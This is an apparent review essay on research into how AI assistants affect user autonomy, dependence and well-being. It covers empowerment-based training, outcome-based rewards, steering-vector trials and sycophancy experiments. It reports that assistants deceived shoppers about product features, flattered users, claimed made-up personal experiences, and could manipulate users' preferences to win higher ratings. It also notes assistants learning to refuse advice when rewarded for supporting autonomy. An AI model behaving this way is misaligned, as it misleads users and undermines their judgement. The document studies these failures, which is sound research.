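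To check o3's grading, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the workers' average rating was 0.583, while each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. o3 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a crowdworker, but people evidently disagree a good deal about what supports someone's agency.

Models differed widely, even within the same company. Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on encouraging learning, at 62.0% and 57.5%, while OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. On social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, but the Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, so averaging its learning and boundaries scores would give about 35% and hide its strength on the first and weakness on the second.

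A model also loses points if it fails to mention its limited ability to have romantic relationships or the danger of emotional dependence. A reply that kindly declined without a warning could therefore score poorly, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models accepted every offer of romance.

The benchmark also mixes support for autonomy with a push towards independence. The statistics student asked not to be told the answer, so guiding her respects her wishes. But a high-scoring model declines to decide for users who want it to, even one who explains that she is too stressed to decide herself. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the scores as optimisation targets. Training on the total score could teach an assistant to turn away people who want a recommendation.

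### Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation

*LifeSide* (2026), a benchmark for long-term companion agents, has a single autonomy score that covers being too directive, making the user's decisions and inducing dependence. If that score rose, a developer wouldn't know which of these had improved. Manir and Oates score them separately in Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation, their system for choosing the best of five replies by its total, U:

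U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

They wrote templates to generate 2,000 dialogues, using 1,400 for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing. The dialogues cover six situations in equal numbers, including reassurance dependence, overprotection and emotional manipulation that passes for care. A very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, generated the replies. Classifiers trained on labelled examples scored each term from 1 to 5.

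The "care" in the name is a number m between 0 and 1, which a separate small model predicts from a written profile of the user's vulnerability. For one of the five replies, a higher m lowers the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, from 0.90 when m is 0 to 0.50 when m is 1. This step includes no instruction to support autonomy. On their own, replies generated this way scored worse than those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, with a dependency risk of 2.396 compared with 2.327.

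The improvement came from choosing among the five, and most of it was lower coercion, as the average scores for all four terms show:

| Term | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of five | Contribution to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.791 | 3.811 | +0.020 |
| Dependency | 2.327 | 2.301 | +0.026 |
| Coercion | 2.053 | 1.891 | +0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |
| Total U | 0.162 | 0.412 | +0.250 |

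Lower coercion would still supply 78% of the gain if all the weights were 1, so its larger weight isn't the main reason for its share. Either the candidates barely differed in how much dependence they encouraged, or the classifier couldn't detect the differences. In both cases, choosing among them could do little to reduce dependence.

One comparison is also hard to explain. When Manir and Oates removed the care-conditioned candidate, U fell to 0.025, well below ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining candidates included a baseline reply generated with little randomness, so picking the highest scorer shouldn't have done much worse than that baseline. Something else probably differed between the runs.

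The human evaluation is too small to be conclusive. One annotator compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14, and chance alone would produce at least 14 about 27% of the time. Manir and Oates also tested the ordinary fine-tuned model, but not the full system, on ten real emotional-support conversations. They describe its dependency risk of 2.26 on these conversations as notably higher than on the synthetic dialogues, but the figure they report for the synthetic dialogues is higher, at 2.327.

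### Empowerment as an objective

Another approach avoids grading replies altogether. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment, which means the influence her actions have on what happens next. The standard definition is

C = max I(actions; later state)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing her actions reveals about the result, and the maximum is over the ways she might choose her actions. If she has four buttons that open four different doors, her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four open the same door, it is zero.

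Nobody can calculate this exactly for a whole computer program, so Ellis and colleagues used an approximation. The influence of the programmer's next piece of text can't exceed the text's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. If p is the probability that a language model assigns to what she wrote, −log₂ p is a rough estimate of that entropy. Predictable text gives her almost no influence, so the assistant can write it for her.

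To train the assistant, they cut each program at a random point and chose the longest continuation for which

−log₂ p < η

The assistant learned to write only the likely continuation and then stop, leaving the next real choice to the programmer. In the simulations, η was 0.32, so the whole continuation had to be at least 80% likely. In the human study, η was 4, which allowed any continuation over about 6% likely, so that assistant was much less cautious.

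In the simulations, the language model Gemma-3-27B played the programmer. Its success rate on difficult coding problems was on average 192% higher (nearly three times as high) with the empowerment assistants than with a fine-tuned baseline. Eighteen people then used two assistants for 15 minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

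| | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The empowerment assistant suggested about a third as much text as the other assistant, and each participant accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 of the other's. Most participants still preferred it. This is encouraging for companies that fear restraint will annoy users, but here restraint meant not interrupting programmers with bad guesses, which is easier to like than not answering a question.

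Ellis and colleagues didn't test how well people could program without help afterwards, and their objective wouldn't detect a decline because it measures the options a person has while the assistant is available. Suppose the worried user can word a difficult email in four distinct ways by herself and in sixteen with the assistant. Her empowerment is then 2 bits alone and 4 bits with the assistant. If, after six months of help, she can think of only two ways alone, her empowerment with the assistant is still 4 bits, but the amount that depends on the assistant has grown from 2 bits to 3. A developer could measure her options with the assistant switched off, much as the tutoring researchers hid the tutor's messages, but she would have to agree to go without it for a while.

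Outside programming, predictability is also a poor guide to what matters. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that automatically carry out actions the user would predictably have taken. If a user rings her sister every Sunday, that call may be the most predictable event in her week. An assistant that messaged her sister instead would free her to do less predictable things, but she would lose the contact with her sister.

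### Choices for show and other ways to score well

An assistant could learn to offer choices that aren't really open. It might tell the user that she can apologise, wait or talk to her colleague, but steer her towards one option by describing it more warmly. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples, has a coding scheme that partly guards against this. Someone who mentions choice without acknowledging the other person's feelings or explaining the reasons earns only level 1, one step above no support. But a trained assistant could add sympathy and a reason as easily as a list of options. A better test would have simulated users pick the option the assistant described least favourably, then check whether it helped them just as well.

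An assistant rewarded for supporting autonomy could also refuse to advise. When Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a reply could count as non-disempowering if it refused, redirected the user to her own values or asked for her consent. An assistant trained on that judgement might learn to refuse because refusing is the simplest of these options. Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy support from neglect, and argue that health workers should give patients relevant information they lack. A grader should therefore deduct points for withholding facts the user needs, as well as for pressing a decision on her.

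Returning every question to the user is harder to detect because good listeners ask questions too. In Fonseca and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4.1 made about 1.8 reflective remarks for each question it asked, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 0.3. Both scored 4.90 on support for autonomy. A developer can't tell from the score alone whether the assistant listened to the user or mostly questioned her.

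Asking users whether they feel free wouldn't solve this. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* describes people who experienced their conversations as self-directed exploration even though the chatbot was limiting how they explored. A user may sincerely report that she made up her own mind even if an assistant chose which questions she considered.

### Users who want a direct answer

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer one complete reply to a round of clarifying questions. Deci and Ryan discuss a similar preference in medicine, where research found that some groups of patients preferred doctors who told them what to do. They respond that doctors should consider the individual patient rather than the group, and that giving recommendations to a patient who wants them supports her autonomy. By this reasoning, an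 assistant that answers a direct question directly is often supporting the user's autonomy.

Choices can be a burden to someone in distress. Fonseca and colleagues point out that acute stress narrows attention and limits how much people can take in at once, so a careful list of six options may be useless to someone who has just had terrible news. Sharma and colleagues add that in an acute crisis an assistant should put the user's immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

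However, people don't always endorse their requests later. Sharma and colleagues found a small number of conversations in which users had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Before writing such a message, an assistant could ask the user what she wants to say. This would add one turn to the conversation, which seems reasonable for a message ending a relationship but not for one cancelling a dentist's appointment. None of these studies followed paying customers, so they don't show how many would leave because of the extra questions.

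An assistant could treat the worried user as the doctor treated the smoker. It could tell her that the email seems fine, mention that she has asked about one most nights this month, and explain that judging the next one herself might make later ones easier. Then it would leave the decision to her. If she said she would rather keep asking, the assistant would have no reason under self-determination theory to refuse, and she could become more dependent on it even though it respected every choice she made. A developer who rewards autonomy support would still need to measure her dependence separately, over months.

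## A well-being mode trained on later outcomes

A developer that tracked users over months could also train a model on what happened to them. Anderson and colleagues propose doing this in an optional mode, which a company would train and test for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They want every provider to offer at least one such mode, but would keep ordinary training for coding, summaries and other work whose quality is immediately obvious. They report no experiment or trained system, so the nearest evidence comes from models trained on simulated users.

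### Concierge, collaborator and coach

The user would first choose a role for the assistant. For the worried user, the three roles might work like this:

| Role | What the assistant does | Possible reply about her email |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Carries out the request | It checks the email and says it's fine |
| Collaborator | Thinks the problem through with her | It asks which sentence bothers her, then gives its own view |
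| Coach | Challenges her when it matters | It points out that she has asked most nights this month and suggests she judge this one herself |

Today's assistants mostly do what users ask and occasionally refuse. In the proposed mode, the assistant would briefly explain any disagreement by citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change its role. It would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. If it noticed one, it would slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wanted it to take a different role, before suggesting outside help.

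The freedom to switch roles also lets users avoid the coach when they most want reassurance. The worried user can change the coach to a concierge at eleven at night and be reassured. If the company then assessed only her conversations with the coach, its figures would leave out those evenings, so it should count all her conversations, whatever the role.

### Signals from a single reply to a whole month

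Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the relationship. The researchers describe three kinds of training signal that could discourage this repeated reassurance, each requiring more resources than the last.

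The easiest option is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with not knowing, encouraging him to consider the other person's point of view, or sympathising without endorsing his interpretation. Researchers would still have to check that these markers predict how people fare later. A fixed checklist may also be wrong for part of a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same user may need reassurance first, then understanding, then practical guidance. For example, "They're probably just busy" might be a good reply the first evening he asks but a bad one on the twentieth.

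A value model predicts the eventual outcome of an unfinished conversation, so the assistant can be rewarded for a reply that improves the predicted outcome. It takes more resources to build because the developer needs a stock of conversations with known outcomes to train it.

The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole trajectories. The developer ranks a series of conversations that ended in clarity above one that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The developer doesn't have to decide which reply made the difference, but the labels are few and take weeks to arrive. If each user has 30 conversations of ten replies and then answers one follow-up, the developer gets one label for every 300 replies.

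Anderson and colleagues would combine these signals with explicit constraints on unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate and manipulation.

### Sharing out the credit

Suppose the man with the romantic worry asks the AI about it on three evenings, and a month later reports either a clear view of the relationship (1) or none (0). If he reports a clear view, simple training gives all three conversations equal credit, even if one of them left him more confused.

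Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, spreads the credit more precisely. The developer assigns each situation a potential Φ, such as a value model's estimate of the chance of a good outcome, and adds to the reward for each step

γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

where γ is the discount factor. The table sets γ at 1 and shows the potential after each evening, with the reward for that step in brackets. In the last step, the real outcome replaces the estimate.

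| | Questions, with one lapse into comfort | Comfort every time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first evening | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After the first | 0.50 (+0.20) | 0.20 (−0.10) |
| After the second | 0.40 (−0.10) | 0.15 (−0.05) |
| After the third | 0.70 (+0.30) | 0.10 (−0.05) |
| Outcome a month later | 1 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.10) |
| Total reward | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The assistant now loses reward for the lapse on the second evening, although the story ended well. The totals differ by 1, as the outcomes do, and would still differ by 1 if the intermediate estimates were wrong. Bad estimates can slow training, but they don't change which behaviour gets the most reward in the end.

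Anderson and colleagues stress that shaping helps with credit assignment, not with choosing the target. If the follow-up measured only how calm the man felt, an accurate value model would raise its estimate after every comforting reply, and the assistant would learn to comfort him sooner.

The guarantee also depends on the last step, the follow-up. If a developer skipped it and rewarded only changes in the estimate, training would reinforce anything that raised the estimate, such as getting the man to type that he now sees things clearly.

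*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind for emotional support. An LLM judge tracked a simulated user's unmet need for empathy in three dimensions, and each reply was rewarded by how much closer it brought that need to zero. On a benchmark of long support conversations, this training raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 68.9 to 84.2. When the researchers instead credited the whole conversation with the sum of these rewards, the score rose only to 73.6, so rewarding each reply separately roughly tripled the gain. But the target was to satisfy the user's need for empathy by the end of the conversation, and the assistant could do that even if the worried user came back every night for a year.

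### Rewards from simulated futures and feelings

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs*, reward a reply for what it leads to. One language model plays the user and another the assistant, and they continue the conversation for up to eight turns. A third model, the critic, judges how much better the user feels. If its score is c and the conversation took n turns, the reply earns

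(c + 1/n) / 2

The researchers turned these scores into yes-or-no labels, trained a small reward model to predict them, and used its predictions to train the assistant. In tests where GPT-4o played both the user and the critic, a model with 7 billion parameters resolved the user's problem in 41.5% of conversations, up from 26.5% with the same prompt but without this training. The critic's judgments about which problems were resolved agreed well with those of human judges.

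The 1/n term discourages long conversations, which may help a user at risk of dependence, but it also favours quick comfort. If the worried user feels much better (c = 0.8) after two turns of reassurance, the reply that began those turns scores 0.65. If she reaches the same state after five turns of working it out herself, the first reply scores 0.50. This difference affects training only when the cut-off for a "yes" falls between the two scores, and it then always favours reassurance. The researchers say they want enduring benefits, but their simulated future ends after eight turns, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure emotional change in real users.

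*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) directly rewards a model for how a simulated user feels. DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, who has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The reward is the final score, after at most ten turns. Training raised a model with 7 billion parameters from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user. Other abilities declined only slightly or improved. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 77.8% to 76.6% and the score for following instructions from 70.4 to 68.6, while coding improved slightly.

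The model's learned behavior is less reassuring. Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Deep empathy included telling the user a personal story, though an AI has none of its own. The training prompt instructed the model to improve its "friend's" mood or make their relationship closer, so relationship-seeking was an explicit goal.

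The simulated users' wishes also determine what a high score means. Of the 500 training scenarios in *RLVER*, 66 involve a user who wants to hear that he wasn't at fault, and 57 involve a user who wants praise. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the assistant can earn its reward by telling users what they hope to hear. Flattery doesn't please every user, since others want critical analysis or help with self-reflection.

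When Wang and colleagues made the simulated users more reserved and less willing to accept the assistant's strategies, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 66.4, and the score of a version that didn't reason before replying fell from 61.7 to 19.8. Both also did worse when tested on these harder users, probably because users who rarely respond well give the model too little to learn from.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the rating until the evaluator had seen the consequences of the assistant's advice. In their main setting, an assistant advises a shopper who can't see the products' features. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. With delayed ratings, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator sees the simulation before rating the advice. The evaluator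 no longer has to predict the outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by making it sound better than it will be.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
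| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the best evidence for training on later outcomes, because real people made the decisions and the better assistant barely lowered immediate satisfaction. It is also an easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and a shopper who wanted 8K before the purchase still wants it afterwards. To simulate the romantic worry, a model would have to invent how the month went, and by the end of a real month the man might want something different from what he wanted at the start.

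### An assistant that changes its own judge

Training on later outcomes relies on what the user later reports, and by then the assistant has had months to influence the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the AI's actions change that state.

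In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating badly and is truly content. She would now give the assistant the highest rating, even though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

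Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Four of them matter most here:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at the start | The assistant holds her to goals she has good reason to drop |
| The user at each moment | It can pay to change her into someone easier to please |
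| The user at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Every version of her, each of whom must be no worse off than with an inactive assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A follow-up after three months uses the third rule, which Carroll and colleagues describe as giving the AI "carte blanche" for influence. They think ordinary training on human preferences resembles this rule. It would be safer to record at the start what the worried user wants to be able to do, as with a graduation goal, and to let her revise it with someone other than the assistant.

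A longer horizon can strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to influence people. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points in the first step, judged by his original values, but gains 100 in every later step, judged by his new ones, so its total is positive from the third step on. A longer horizon discourages clickbait, however, because clickbait gains attention now but loses trust later. Training on outcomes over months would therefore discourage nightly reassurance if users came to regret it, but encourage it if they came to like needing it.

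One remedy is to penalise changes in users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), earlier work by Carroll and others, presents a way to predict how a recommender will shift its users' preferences before deployment and to compare those shifts with ones the researchers consider safe. Recommenders trained with this penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, and their estimates correlated strongly with the true values. Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so a company could check such a model only by how well it predicted behaviour.

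Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive to manipulate instead in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The developer calculates this reward by assuming that the delicate part changes as it would have under some default action.

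Suppose the worried user rates how well she is coping from 0 to 10, and would have said 5 without the assistant. With it, her life has improved enough for a 6 by her old standards, but she says 8 because she now thinks of nightly checking as normal. An ordinary outcome reward credits the assistant with three points, while a path-specific objective that treats her standards as the delicate part credits it with one.

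Separating the one point from the other two is difficult. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step, so the developer would need a model of how her standards change. The objective also permits side effects. An assistant with no motive to make her dependent could still do so by comforting her for other reasons, and dependence seems to be the kind of state that develops without anyone intending it.

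Another drawback is that if the developer treats her need for reassurance as delicate, the assistant has no incentive to reduce that need or to increase it. Therapy, teaching and coaching all work by changing people, so an objective that ignores such changes would remove much of the reason for having a coach.

### Can anyone measure the benefit?

To build a well-being mode, Anderson and colleagues would ask volunteers a few questions days or weeks after a conversation, use the answers for evaluation first, and train on them only once researchers had validated them. Studies could use standard questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Critics can reasonably say that follow-ups are sparse, noisy and biased, and that collecting them invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is hard, but reply that companies already train on engagement and approval, which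 also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits the results.

This reply is a better argument for evaluation than for training. A monthly or yearly life-satisfaction score is too imprecise to teach a model anything, even though current signals are poor, and detecting small effects would again require thousands of users. Questions about a particular goal, such as whether the man has talked to the person he is unsure about, would probably be more informative.

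There may also be little benefit to detect. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but Anderson and colleagues report that doing so did not improve their well-being. A company that measured success by how often users took its advice would have counted this as a success. A better-trained assistant might do more good than existing ones, but its developer would have to show this against a comparison group.

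### Paternalism and product design

Training for well-being requires somebody to define it, and a model acting as a coach can start scolding users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the balance between users' short-term wishes and their long-term well-being as an open question. Anderson and colleagues would let users pick the model's role, hear the reasons for any challenge and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want companies to audit those too.

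Letting users choose the mode protects them from the company, but it doesn't solve Alice's problem. If the worried user picks the coach on a calm day and dismisses it on a bad one, the assistant can follow only one of those decisions. She could agree in advance that a change of role takes effect the next morning, except in an emergency. An optional mode also can't help people who never choose it, and those who most enjoy being reassured may be the least likely to choose it.

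Others accept the aim but would not change the model's training. A company can add role buttons, reminders and new instructions within days, and withdraw them as quickly if users object. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting such features, and that later updates may gradually weaken them. The tutoring results somewhat support the critics, because a strong model with detailed instructions was better at avoiding excessive help than a smaller model trained to avoid it. However, those tests covered single lessons with simulated students, whereas a coach has to keep withholding easy answers for months from a real person who has learned how to ask for them.

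## How users rate assistants that invite less attachment

An assistant that withholds easy answers or keeps some distance may be less pleasant to talk to, so a company deciding whether to train one will want to know how much user satisfaction it would lose. The best evidence comes from a spring 2025 trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers varied how strongly an assistant invited a personal bond and asked people to rate it every weekday for a month.

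### How the researchers varied friendliness

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers that represent the text. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own to push its behaviour in a particular direction. If h is the model's list at one layer and v is the steering vector, the model continues from

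h + kv

where k is a multiplier that the researchers choose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies. Kirk also led the paper on socioaffective alignment. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with jokes, claimed feelings and experiences, or signs of personal interest in the user. The other was distant and formal. Adding the vector makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely.

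The trial used five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with k set to −1, −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behavior), 0.5 and 1. The researchers also scored 100 other models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a k of 0.28, so ordinary assistants are already somewhat relationship-seeking.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. Halfway through a conversation, simulated users asked for a different style, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. In response, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

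The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a setting of k, a type of topic (emotional or political), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

### Ratings and attachment over four weeks

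The table compares the two positive settings with the two negative ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Lead of relationship-seeking models |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

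People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models more but found them no more useful. Those models' lead on engagingness shrank from about 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the distant models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings for the distant models. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, though ratings may well have levelled off before then.

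Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as some gamblers do. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly with the sadness question, which they call separation distress. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and faster with the friendlier models.

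Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end of the study. The behavioural evidence is also weaker than the questionnaire evidence. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The rate didn't differ significantly between relationship-seeking and distant models, partly because many people said goodbye to even the most distant one.

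In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen says that people "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". But the trial measured how likely people thought they were to seek companionship, not whether they did.

After four weeks, relationship-seeking models had not measurably improved users' emotional or social health, on average, compared with distant models. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people. The confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than about 0.1 in either. Making an assistant more distant would therefore probably not harm the average user over a month, although it could still harm a small group.

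Friendliness made the assistant more appealing only up to a point. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a k of about 0.5, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. This is awkward for developers, because the setting users enjoy most also fosters the most attachment. A company could make today's typical assistant, at 0.28, a little friendlier and so make it both more popular and more likely to foster attachment.

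### The estimate of one extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues looked for dependence in individuals by estimating whether how much each person liked and wanted the AI rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% came to like it less but want it more, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

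Using relationship-seeking models instead of distant ones raised the share of people with this last pattern from roughly 21% to 25%. That difference of about 4.3 percentage points is equivalent to one additional person for every 23 users. The estimate was one for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed politics with a distant one.

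These figures are early warnings and don't count people with a disorder. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by two points and whose enjoyment fell by one could be grouped with someone who thought about the AI all day. The statistical test was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, so a standard two-sided test would put the result at the usual threshold of 0.05.

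The trial has other limits. It used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far weaker than current models, and people may tire less quickly of a better conversationalist. The researchers chose a general population, so the averages are weak evidence about very lonely people. They also paid participants to talk on a schedule about assigned kinds of topic. Participants couldn't switch to a rival or campaign for the old version, as some users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how many customers a company would lose.

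Comparisons between the two trials are weaker still, because people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. People who used the AI for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who used it once, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

The vector also affected sycophancy. In separate tests, the model's score rose from 36.9% at k = −1.5 to 88.6% at k = 1.5, so some of the friendlier models' early lead may have come from agreeing with people.

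### What agreement does to ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect of agreement alone in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The table shows how endorsement changed people's answers in the first and third experiments.

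| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. If the worried user had been rude to her colleague, an assistant that told her she hadn't been would get a better rating and make her less likely to apologise.

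Honesty probably lowers ratings less than these results suggest. In the live chat, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the same title). Few developers would want an assistant like that, and people still rated its replies only modestly lower. Ratings would probably fall less for an assistant that asked how the colleague might have seen things. The experiments had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

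The first experiment also varied tone. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to ratings of quality or to people's intention to return, though participants read only one reply, which is too little to form a bond. For a first impression, agreement seems to matter more than warmth, so a company might be able to stop its assistant from claiming to have feelings without losing much user approval, as long as it kept the flattery. This would reduce relationship-seeking, but users would still be just as misled.

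Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings once, right after the reply or conversation, but a longer trial suggests that the appeal of agreement lasts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. They consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful than the others and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version.

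In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood as the weeks went by. Perhaps people tire of a machine's jokes and claimed feelings sooner than of hearing that they are right. But the trials also differed in their models, countries and topics. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something questionable, when approval may be especially welcome.

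The people with the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend measurably less time with other people. A developer who rewarded an assistant for users' offline social activity would therefore have missed this harm.

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels. The sycophantic one was the clear favorite, with 54.6% wanting to continue with it, but the other 45.4% chose an assistant that didn't simply agree with them.

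### Approval of disempowering conversations

Experiments show what people prefer when researchers control the assistant. For its study of disempowerment, Anthropic looked at what users approved of in practice. Sharma and colleagues had language models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- Claude could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are conspiring against him.
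- The user hands Claude a moral judgement, such as whether she is a good person.
- The user hands Claude a personal decision or action, such as what to write to a partner.

The study uses the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does next. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

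The researchers measured approval using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All three kinds of disempowering conversation had above-average approval.

The pattern changed when a transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, apparently because most of them went on believing it. Users who had acted or judged against their own values rated their conversations well below average. This second result is partly circular, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of harm, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. It still shows that approval can depend on whether the user has seen the consequences.

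The ratings also have no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to rely on their own judgement.

The researchers also compared Anthropic's standard preference model, which had barely changed the share of disempowering replies, with two artificial selectors. One avoided disempowering replies whenever it could, and the other always chose them. The standard model's results fell between the two, so a developer who wanted less disempowerment would have to add a separate penalty or constraint.

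### When to ask users

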